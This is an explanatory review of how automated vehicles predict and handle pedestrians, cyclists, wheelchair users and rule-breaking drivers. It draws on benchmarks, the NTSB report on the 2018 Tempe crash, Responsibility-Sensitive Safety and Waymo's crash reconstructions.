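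Pedestrians may also stop or turn back partway across the road. The same review describes pedestrians who start to cross, decide the gap is too small and return to the kerb. In dense traffic, others cross one lane at a time and wait in the road for the next gap. Software that predicts that everyone who starts crossing will keep going will be wrong in both cases. Distracted people may not look at all. Customs also vary, and stepping into moving traffic is normal in some cities but rare in others.

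### Predicting whether someone will cross

The simplest prediction task is to determine whether a pedestrian will cross the road. In the usual test, software receives about half a second of video and estimates the probability that the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. Its inputs can include the pedestrian's position, movement, body pose and head direction, the car's speed, and nearby crossings and traffic lights.

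Most researchers use two collections of dashcam video. JAAD has 346 short clips from North America and Europe, and PIE has more than six hours from Toronto. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93.3% on the whole of JAAD and 89.9% on PIE, but only 73.8% on the JAAD subset that concentrates on people who are crossing or about to. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the full JAAD set adds about 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing, most of whom are presumably easy to classify.

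Accuracy is a poor measure of crossing prediction when few pedestrians cross. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports 91% accuracy on the full JAAD set. Its system correctly predicted 78% of the crossings, and 26% of its crossing predictions were false alarms. These figures imply that only about 18% of the cases were crossings, so a program that always predicted "not crossing" would have been about 82% accurate.

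A car often needs more than two seconds' notice that someone will cross. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) studied predictions up to four seconds ahead. In the Toronto videos, movement was a weak clue that early, because 38% of people who later crossed were moving towards the road, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Head direction was much more informative, as 73% of those who later crossed had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of the rest.

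Vinkestijn and You therefore gave a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, a list of seven cues to check, such as head direction, traffic lights and other people crossing. They trained it on the Toronto videos and combined it with TrEP, an existing model that analyses movement. They then tested several systems on JAAD without training them on it. The scores below give the probability that a system rates a random person who crosses as more likely to cross than a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

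| System | Toronto, 1 s ahead | Toronto, 4 s ahead | JAAD, 1 s ahead | JAAD, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP (movement) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| PVIM (movement and position) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GLANCE-LT, vision-language model only | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GLANCE-LT with TrEP | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

All four systems did far worse on the unfamiliar videos. The vision-language model held up best at four seconds, but JAAD supplied only 59 test cases at that range, so the differences between systems may be partly luck. The drop from the Toronto results is too large and consistent to be explained by luck.

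In the same study, the vision-language model's F1 score, which combines missed crossings with false alarms, was 0.55 at four seconds with all seven cues and 0.56 with the car's speed alone. The cars in these videos had human drivers, who had probably begun to slow for people they expected to cross. The model may therefore have partly learned the drivers' own predictions. An automated car has no human driver to provide those predictions, and using its own braking as evidence that someone was about to cross would be circular.

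### Predicting the path

A planner also needs a forecast of where a person will be at each moment. Path forecasting models take a few seconds of someone's past positions, often with a map and the positions of other people, and predict the next few seconds. Good ones produce several paths with a probability for each. If a woman is equally likely to carry on along the pavement or turn into the road, a single averaged path would run diagonally between the two, where she is unlikely to go.

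Researchers score a path by its distance from what the person really did. If $p_t$ is her true position at step $t$ and $\hat{p}_t$ is the predicted one, the average and final displacement errors over $T$ steps are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert$$

Suppose a man walks beside the kerb at 1.5 m/s and after one second turns at right angles into the road. The software assigns a 90% probability to a path that continues straight and 10% to one that turns when he does but crosses at 1.2 m/s.

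| Seconds ahead | Error of the straight path | Error of the turning path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 2.1 m | 0.3 m |
| 3 | 4.2 m | 0.6 m |
| ADE | 2.1 m | 0.3 m |
| FDE | 4.2 m | 0.6 m |

Many benchmarks score only the most accurate of the predicted paths, often out of 20. By that rule the software has an error of just 0.3 m here, even though it gave the dangerous path only a 10% probability. The planner has to act before the most accurate path can be identified, and it might not brake for a risk that low.

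Averaging prediction errors over many pedestrians can hide the dangerous case. If the software is off by 0.1 m for each of 99 pedestrians who keep walking along the pavement, and by 2.1 m for one who turns into the road, the mean error is 0.12 m. A rival program that predicts the turn but is off by 0.2 m for everyone would rank lower. The mean also ignores direction, though a 1 m error towards the road can decide whether the car hits someone, while the same error along the pavement is harmless.

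A fairer test would report errors separately for people who enter the road and count how often the software fails to predict a conflict with the car. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) moves in this direction by basing its forecasts on time to collision and the places where people cross.

Path predictors also have trouble with unfamiliar places. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to write and repeatedly improve simple forecasting rules on one group of pedestrian recordings. On a different set, filmed by drones, those rules beat every neural network in the comparison, including some of the most advanced. The networks had apparently learned patterns specific to the places in their training data. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) reports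 that models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross performed up to 15% worse on Indian roads, where many crossings have no signals.

More varied training data helps models predict how people move. According to *DeepUrban* (2026), adding drone recordings of busy urban locations to the nuScenes training data reduced displacement errors by up to 44%. The system in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2025) adapts to a new place from a few examples of how people move there, without retraining, and it beat models that had been retrained for the purpose. However, a few examples are unlikely to include unusual behavior, such as a child chasing a ball.

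### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at night in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) under software control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her.

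| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
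| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 110 m away, and the car could have stopped in roughly 40 m. The prediction software failed for two reasons. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer calculate that she was moving sideways. It also based its predictions on the object's category, so it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

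Even after the software recognised the danger, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. If the car still could not avoid a collision after the delay, it was designed to warn the operator and slow down gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had started braking when the software recognised the emergency, building up to 7 m/s² over a third of a second, it would have hit her at about 23 mph (37 km/h).

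The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also cited Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and weak state oversight as contributing factors. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

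Uber later changed the software so that it keeps a person's earlier positions when the classification changes, allows for people crossing anywhere, and brakes hard even when it can only reduce the impact. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 88 m away and stopped the car in time. This result is encouraging, but engineers can easily fix software to avoid a crash when they already know how it happened.

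Driverless cars now encounter jaywalkers every day, and the Waymo car in Santa Monica braked for a girl crossing away from the crosswalk, but too late to avoid hitting her. Waymo's *New Study*, published in 2025, reports that the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and it covers only the cities and conditions in which the company chooses to drive.

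### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Several studies have tested whether detectors miss some groups of pedestrians more than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on street images containing 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children. The next table gives the average miss rates by day and at night.

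| Group | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| People with lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| People with darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The gap between adults and children is the most convincing result, because it was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The exact figure for children at night is less certain, because it is based on only about 70 children. Size probably explains much of the gap, since a 1.2 m child has to be about a third closer than a 1.75 m adult to look equally tall in the image.

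Detectors that have become better at detecting adults have not necessarily improved as much at detecting children. In 2019, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* found that 27 of 33 older methods missed children more often than adults, at about 1.3 times the adult rate on average. In Li and colleagues' tests, one of the two most accurate detectors missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a ratio of about five. The two studies used different images, so their ratios aren't strictly comparable.

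Some earlier studies found that detectors missed people with darker skin more often. But Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average among 3,513 people, and three of their detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested a newer type of detector on photographs and in simulated fog and darkness, and found that skin tone and body size could both affect detection, depending on who was in the scene, the weather and the distance. Differences in how far away or how well lit each group is in a set of street photographs could explain some of the disagreement between studies.

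Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, analysed 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and found that eight detectors tended to miss people seen from the side. This is worrying because people crossing in front of a car usually appear side-on. Hidden legs also reduced detection more than a hidden head did, which matters because parked cars tend to hide pedestrians' legs.

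All these tests used research detectors on single camera images. A robotaxi also has lidar and radar and gets many chances to detect the same person, so it should miss far fewer people. It is unclear whether the gap between children and adults also shrinks, because companies generally do not publish detection rates by age.

Planning decisions can also treat pedestrians unequally. Human drivers yield less readily to pedestrians of some racial groups, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) warns that language models can reproduce such biases if developers use them to make driving decisions.

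### Cyclists, e-scooter riders and wheelchair users

A cyclist at 20 km/h covers 11 m in two seconds, about four times as far as a walker. She can't turn on the spot, so her path over the next second is easier to predict than a pedestrian's, but because she moves faster, predictions further ahead can be wrong by many metres.

Cyclists also use the road in more ways than drivers or pedestrians do. *A systematic review of safety-critical scenarios* (Deshmukh, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 47 dangerous situations from 39 papers. The cyclists in them weave across the lane, stand up on the pedals to accelerate, or take the whole lane to prepare for a left turn. Software that predicts a cyclist will stay near the kerb interprets taking the lane as a sudden swerve. Some cyclists ride against the traffic, which leaves much less time to react. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 30 m behind a cyclist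 doing 20 km/h, reaches her in 3.6 seconds, but if she is riding towards it, they meet in 1.5 seconds.

An autonomous vehicle's passengers can endanger cyclists by opening a door in front of them. Waymo (2024) says its Safe Exit feature helps reduce such collisions.

E-scooter riders are easy to misclassify because they stand upright like pedestrians but can travel as fast as cyclists. If the software classifies a rider travelling at 20 km/h as a pedestrian and assumes a top speed of 2 m/s, it will predict that he covers at most 4 m in two seconds, when he will cover 11 m. Keeping the rider's measured speed when his classification changes, as Uber's revised software does for any road user, would prevent much of this error. Deshmukh and colleagues list e-scooters as a separate category but describe no specific situation involving them.

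Wheelchair users sit lower than most adults stand, so parked cars hide them more easily. A detector may also merge a wheelchair user and the person pushing into one object, or detect only the person pushing. Wheelchair users take no steps, so a vehicle can't use leg movement to predict where they will go, and they may travel along the road to reach a dropped kerb. A powered wheelchair can also turn on the spot.

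Training data on people who use mobility aids in traffic is scarce. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that an earlier collection of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids covers only indoor scenes such as hospitals. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers, and sorted them into nine categories that distinguish, for example, an empty wheelchair from an occupied one. They also compared seven detectors, which gives developers a baseline. However, volunteers following a researcher's plan may not move as people do in traffic.

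### Will people step in front of cars that always yield?

Pedestrians also adapt to cars. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) argued that safe automated cars would give pedestrians control of the street. He compared a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians usually give way, even where they have priority, because a driver may be drunk or distracted and a collision would hurt them far more than the driver. An automated car would be neither drunk nor distracted, so pedestrians could step out and expect it to stop.

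A simple version of the game shows what changes. Suppose a pedestrian saves $b$ seconds by going first, considers being hit as bad as losing $c$ seconds, and believes the driver will fail to yield with probability $q$. Going first is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If a pedestrian would save 10 seconds by crossing in front of a car and counts a collision as a loss of a million seconds, she should cross only if fewer than about 1 driver in 100,000 would fail to stop. She can't trust human drivers that much, but she might trust an automated car. Millard-Ball limits the argument to cases where the car has enough room to brake. He expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres, and says planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or with streets designed for walking.

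The argument has two weak points. First, it depends on people knowing which cars are automated, a condition that Millard-Ball himself raised, according to The Drive. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), 37 people repeatedly cycled past a car that seemed to have no driver, and only 30% mentioned this without prompting. Waymo cars are easier to recognise because of their roof sensors, and people in cities with many of them have had years to learn how they behave.

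The other weak point is the assumption that automated cars always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* journalist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot, Waymo said its cars consider whether people seem about to cross, and might not stop if cars in the next lane don't. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, and Koopman agreed that they should stop. A year later, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described the cars as more assertive and less patient with pedestrians.

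Evidence that people exploit cautious cars is mostly anecdotal. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* opens with an imaginary scene in which a man strolls in front of a Waymo car against the signal. The evidence lacks counts of how often people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same streets, and data on whether the difference grows over time.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a small automated car. The car was programmed to become more likely to yield as the two came closer, but never certain to, so that people would not push in every time. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. They behaved as if a collision or a near miss were only as bad as a 3-second delay.

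That low figure is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. For safety, the car moved at only 0.2 m/s and a passenger could stop it at any moment. He had to stop it three times, and the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing him. This suggests that some people will take risks once they know a vehicle must stop, although these participants were playing a game and faced almost no danger.

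A car that sometimes refuses to yield would be harder to exploit. But the threat works only if the car would actually carry it out, and it would equally endanger someone who had not noticed the car. Soni and Fox suggest that the car could come uncomfortably close to people instead of risking a collision. That may be tolerable at walking pace, but at 30 km/h a small error in predicting a pedestrian's next step would turn a near miss into an injury. Slowing early while continuing to roll forward is a safer way to discourage people from pushing in, because the car can still stop if they do.

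### Displays that signal what the car will do

A driverless car has no one to wave a pedestrian across, so some developers have added external displays. Waymo's cars show icons on the roof sensor to signal to pedestrians that the car is yielding.

*Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) tested several kinds of signal by showing 61 people videos of an approaching car. The car appeared 80 m away at 50 km/h, and after three seconds it either kept its speed or began to yield. Some versions had flashing icons that matched the car's behaviour, while others had a text label or visible roof sensors. The car's movement influenced people's decisions most. Moving pedestrian icons helped them decide faster, but the text label and roof sensors had no significant effect and took up more of their attention.

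A car's movement is a strong signal because people already rely on it. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed junctions in three European cities and found that drivers and pedestrians seldom used gestures. Braking early and clearly is therefore a signal most people already understand, and it also makes them safer if they misread it.

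A display can do harm when it is wrong or when people trust it too much. Deshmukh and colleagues describe an experiment in which incorrect or contradictory messages reduced pedestrians' trust in some cases, while in others pedestrians kept trusting the display even though the car was malfunctioning. A correct message can also mislead, because an icon showing that one car is yielding applies only to that car, and the driver in the next lane may not have seen the pedestrian.

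## Human drivers who speed, cut in or break the rules

Drivers are easier to predict than pedestrians in most respects. A car can't turn on the spot, lanes guide its path, and traffic rules determine who goes first. Drivers who break the rules are harder to predict, and the right response depends on what they are doing. For example, braking hard may be the best response to a car running a red light but the worst when a car is following too closely.

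### Telling the behaviours apart

Speeding mainly makes gaps in traffic harder to judge. An oncoming car 70 m away arrives in 5 seconds at 50 km/h but in 3.2 seconds at 80 km/h. An automated car that needs 4 seconds to turn left across its path has enough time only in the first case. Radar measures the oncoming car's speed directly, so the automated car can avoid misjudging the gap as long as its software isn't built on the assumption that everyone keeps to the limit.

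A driver who is about to run a red light often reveals it by failing to slow down. Stopping at the line from 50 km/h takes moderate braking of 3.2 m/s² from 30 m away, but 8 m/s² from 12 m away, about the limit on dry asphalt. At 12 m, the driver is less than a second from the line. An autonomous car waiting at a green light can delay its start, but one approaching at 50 km/h needs 1.4 seconds' warning to stop, so it has to begin slowing before it is clear whether the other driver will stop.

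An automated car should brake more gently when another driver is tailgating it. Suppose the driver follows 10 m behind at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes a second to react, and then brakes exactly as hard as the automated car. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², he hits it after 1.75 seconds at a closing speed of 29 km/h. If it brakes at 3 m/s², he has almost 4 seconds to notice that he must brake harder. The automated car can leave a longer gap ahead so that it rarely needs to brake hard, or move over and let him pass.

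When a driver cuts in front of an autonomous vehicle at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. The danger is that the autonomous vehicle will have too little room if that car brakes. Slowing slightly to rebuild the gap is usually enough, unless the other car is much slower.

An automated car and a wrong-way driver, each travelling at 30 m/s, close a 250 m gap in about 4 seconds. Braking alone can't prevent the crash if the other driver keeps coming, so the automated car has to leave the lane. Its software also must not assume that every vehicle travels in its lane's direction. A similar assumption about lanes led to errors by Uber's car in Tempe.

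Impaired and distracted drivers may not break any rule until the last moment. At 30 m/s, a car pointing one degree off course drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and can cross the 0.9 m between its side and the lane marking in 1.7 seconds. Weaving and late braking can be signs of impairment or distraction. An automated car should avoid driving beside a car that shows them, because its driver may not react to anything the automated car does.

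### Predicting drivers together

Drivers react to each other, so forecasting each one separately can make unlikely combinations seem probable. Suppose two cars are about to merge into one lane, and each is equally likely to go first. If software forecasts them independently, it gives a 25% probability to both going at once and another 25% to both waiting. In practice, one nearly always goes first and the other follows. Joint prediction gives probabilities to combinations of paths and can rule out most of the predicted collisions. Planning software also has to account for how the other driver would respond to each move the automated car could make. A driver who would hold his speed if the automated car waited might slow down if it signalled and edged over.

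GameFormer (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023) builds this into a neural network that forecasts everyone's path, then revises each forecast several times in response to the others. The number of rounds can be small because, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out, people don't reason to unlimited depth about what others expect them to do. Some drivers plan ahead and others react instinctively.

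GameFormer was among the most accurate systems of its time on Waymo's test of interacting road users, but it had a miss rate of about 45%, meaning that none of its six joint forecasts put both road users close enough to where they went. The forecasts extended up to 8 seconds ahead, so many of the misses would matter little to a planner that updates several times a second.

Unusual driving makes prediction much worse. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Zhang, Hu and colleagues searched for small, physically possible changes to a car's recent path that would mislead three prediction models. The changes raised prediction errors by more than 150%, and in some cases a planner relying on the forecasts made an unsafe decision. Few real drivers would follow the worst possible path by accident, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an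 estimate of everyday performance. But it shows that the models depend heavily on other drivers moving in familiar ways, which a drunk driver may not do.

### Estimating how cooperative a driver is

One way to predict whether a driver will let someone in is to estimate how much he cares about other people's time. Psychologists call this social value orientation and describe it with an angle $\varphi$. In the form that *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses, a person acts to maximise

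$$U = \cos(\varphi)\,U_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,U_{\text{other}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the benefits to the person and to others. At 0° he considers only himself, at 45° he weighs both equally, and at 90° he considers only others.

Suppose letting a car in from a slip road would delay a driver by 2 seconds and save the merging driver 3. The first driver gives way if $3\sin\varphi > 2\cos\varphi$, which means $\varphi$ is above about 34°.

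The automated car has to infer how cooperative a driver is from what he does. Suppose it considers him equally likely to be selfish or cooperative, and that 20% of selfish drivers and 70% of cooperative ones would open a gap at this point. If he opens one, the probability that he is cooperative rises to 78%. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) treats the angle as a hidden quantity to estimate in this way during motorway merging.

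Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues brought social value orientation to automated driving in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). According to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), they inferred how cooperative drivers were from the paths the drivers took when merging and turning left across traffic, then used the resulting predictions to plan the automated car's path. The team reported that including social value orientation reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%.

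Researchers disagree about how stable the angle is. *SocialTraj* (2025) feeds the angle into a neural network that generates possible paths, and assumes that a driver's preferences stay the same over a short period. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lets the angle change over time and notes that few studies have estimated it from recordings of real traffic.

A bigger difficulty is that the method treats every action as a choice. If a driver looking at his phone fails to open a gap, the software classifies him as selfish, which is harmless because the automated car waits. The error is dangerous when a drunk driver happens to slow down, because the software classifies him as generous and the automated car may pull out in front of him when he hasn't seen it.

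### Planning as a game

Game-theoretic planners treat the two drivers' decisions as linked. In the merging example, each driver can press on or hold back. The table shows simplified outcomes, in seconds gained or lost.

| | Human driver gives way | Human driver keeps his speed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car merges now | Car gains 3, human loses 1 | Crash |
| Automated car waits | Car gains 0, human loses 1 | Car gains 0, human loses 0 |

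A Nash equilibrium is an outcome that neither driver could improve by changing only their own action. Here there are two equilibria, one in which the autonomous car merges and the human gives way, and one in which the human keeps their speed and the car waits. The mathematics doesn't determine which will happen. If both expect to go first, they crash, and if each expects the other to go, both hesitate. Human drivers settle who goes first with small cues, such as an early change of speed.

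A Stackelberg game removes the ambiguity by making the automated car the leader. It chooses its action $a$ on the assumption that the human will then choose his best response $b^*(a)$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; U_{\text{car}}\big(a,\, b^*(a)\big)$$

In the example, the car merges because it predicts that the human driver will give way. This makes the car less timid, but the manoeuvre depends on the driver having noticed it. If a crash again counts as 100,000 lost seconds, merging to save 3 seconds is worthwhile only if fewer than about 3 drivers in 100,000 would fail to respond. The car therefore needs evidence that this particular driver is paying attention.

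An autonomous car can gather some information about a human driver by acting. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a planner that combines the leader's role with actions meant to reveal the human's state of mind. For instance, the car could move slightly towards the lane marking to see whether the driver beside it slows, and it can still move back if he doesn't.

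*Driving is a Game* (2025) instead uses iterative best response. The planner adjusts the car's plan to the predicted paths of others, adjusts those predictions to the new plan, and repeats. If the plan and predictions stop changing, they are close to a Nash equilibrium. According to the paper, earlier work had not combined the best available predictors and planners in this kind of loop.

All of these planners require a model of what the other driver wants, which the 2026 survey of mixed traffic describes as demanding to specify. A driver who runs a red light may be acting rationally, either because he values a few seconds far more than the planner assumes or because he doesn't know the light is red. If the payoffs in the game are wrong, the planner makes confident but wrong predictions about him, so the automated car also needs a safety check that doesn't depend on guessing his motives.

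### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known check of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and automated driving technology. They argued that test miles alone could never prove a car safe enough. They estimated that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

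RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, not that it is never in one. A car boxed in on a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

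The third rule means that a green light doesn't entitle a car to drive into someone who is running a red one.

For the first rule, the model assumes the worst behaviour it considers reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as it is expected to. The car behind speeds up throughout its response time, then brakes only moderately. The gap it needs is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}$$

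or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the greatest acceleration during that time, $a_{\text{own}}$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and $a_{\text{lead}}$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m while responding and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs $31^2/8 = 120.1$ m to stop. The front car stops in $30^2/16 = 56.3$ m. The required gap is

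$$15.25 + 120.1 - 56.3 \approx 79\ \text{m}$$

or 2.6 seconds of travel. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Own car always brakes at 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| Response takes 1 s | 103 m |
| Own car manages only 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| Lead car hits something and stops instantly | 135 m |

Most of the 79 m comes from assuming that the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one.

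### When someone cuts in or breaks an assumption

Suppose a driver doing 30 m/s moves into the lane only 25 m ahead of the automated car. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The cars are already too close lengthwise, so the sideways movement creates the danger, and the driver cutting in has the duty to stop moving over. If the driver doesn't, the fifth rule requires the automated car to take evasive action if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

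An automated car can restore a safe gap fairly quickly by slowing down. If it slows to 25 m/s while the car ahead stays at 30 m/s, the required gap falls from 79 m to 41 m. If it responds after half a second, brakes at 4 m/s² to 25 m/s and holds that speed, it reaches a safe gap about 4 seconds after the cut-in.

The automated car is vulnerable until then. If the other driver brakes at 8 m/s² right after cutting in, and the automated car brakes at only 4 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay, it hits the other car at a closing speed of 52 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay, it stops 10 m behind the other car. The 4 m/s² in the formula is a minimum for planning, and a car in real danger should brake as hard as the road and the traffic behind allow.

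The same is true when the lead car crashes into something and stops almost at once, which breaks the assumption about its braking. At the supposedly safe gap of 79 m, an automated car that accelerated during its response time and then braked at 4 m/s² would hit the lead car at 76 km/h. If it braked at 8 m/s² instead, it would stop about 4 m short.

When a car is driving the wrong way, RSS requires both cars to brake, with the wrong-way car braking harder. Even if both braked at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s, they would need a gap of 271 m to avoid colliding. A drunk wrong-way driver may not brake at all, in which case the formula no longer guarantees safety.

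### Criticisms of the model

The most practical objection is that such gaps are too long for real traffic. If every car kept 79 m at 30 m/s, a lane would carry about 1,300 cars an hour, whereas a busy freeway lane can carry more than 2,000. Drivers would also be tempted to cut in front of an automated car that left 79 m, and the car would have to keep dropping back.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the parameters as a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and want regulators to set them. An automated car may reasonably use a shorter response time and stronger braking than a human driver, and the table shows how much this shortens the distance. However, each reduction depends on a more optimistic assumption. IEEE 2846, the standard on such assumptions, does not specify the values.

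Physical conditions are a harder problem. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast showed that slopes, bends and changes in friction can all invalidate the basic formula, especially if they change while the car is braking. Allowing for the worst combination everywhere would make the car extremely slow. They propose dividing the operating limits into many narrow sets of conditions, each with its own values. The car must then recognise which set applies, and the proof no longer holds if it gets this wrong. The criticism came partly from within Mobileye's parent company, Intel, where Weast worked.

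*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the following-distance rules, including the rule for cars driving towards each other. The proof makes an error in the mathematics unlikely, but it can't show that a particular driver will stay within the assumptions or that the sensors have measured the gap correctly. Mobileye addresses sensor errors by having at least two independent systems able to detect each object, though fog can degrade both at once.

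Some critics also object to RSS's focus on blame, because a crash hurts passengers just as badly when someone else causes it. The fifth rule partly addresses this objection, but it applies only once a situation is dangerous. A car could follow RSS and still spend a long time beside a weaving driver when a careful person would have dropped back. RSS is therefore better as a minimum standard than as a complete description of good driving.

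### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can't ask people to run red lights in front of a test car, so they recreate crashes in simulation. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, reconstructed the vehicles' movements in 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software.

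Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports 91 simulations and distinguishes the initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, from the responder, who had to react. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the initiator, mostly by obeying signals, giving way and choosing adequate gaps. This result is unsurprising, because the software doesn't drive drunk or run red lights.

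The other 39 simulations are the ones that test how the Waymo car copes with bad drivers. It avoided 82% of those crashes and made another 10% less severe. According to Waymo, as reported by 9to5Google, smooth, consistent driving was generally enough, without hard braking or an urgent swerve. In the remaining three simulations (8%), another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, much as in the original crash.

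These figures probably overstate the advantage over human drivers in general, because the sample contains only crashes that a human responder failed to avoid. Waymo's later comparison with the attentive-driver benchmark, on 16 such conflicts, partly corrects for this. The reconstructions also rely on police reports, which can leave speeds and paths uncertain, and a small change in timing can turn a crash into a near miss. Still, in both the replays and the robotaxi crash records, being hit from behind appears to be the hardest type of crash for an automated car to prevent.

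### Who causes robotaxi crashes?

Several groups have studied the crash reports that NHTSA requires companies to file. Their findings agree closely, but all rely on the companies' own descriptions of the crashes.

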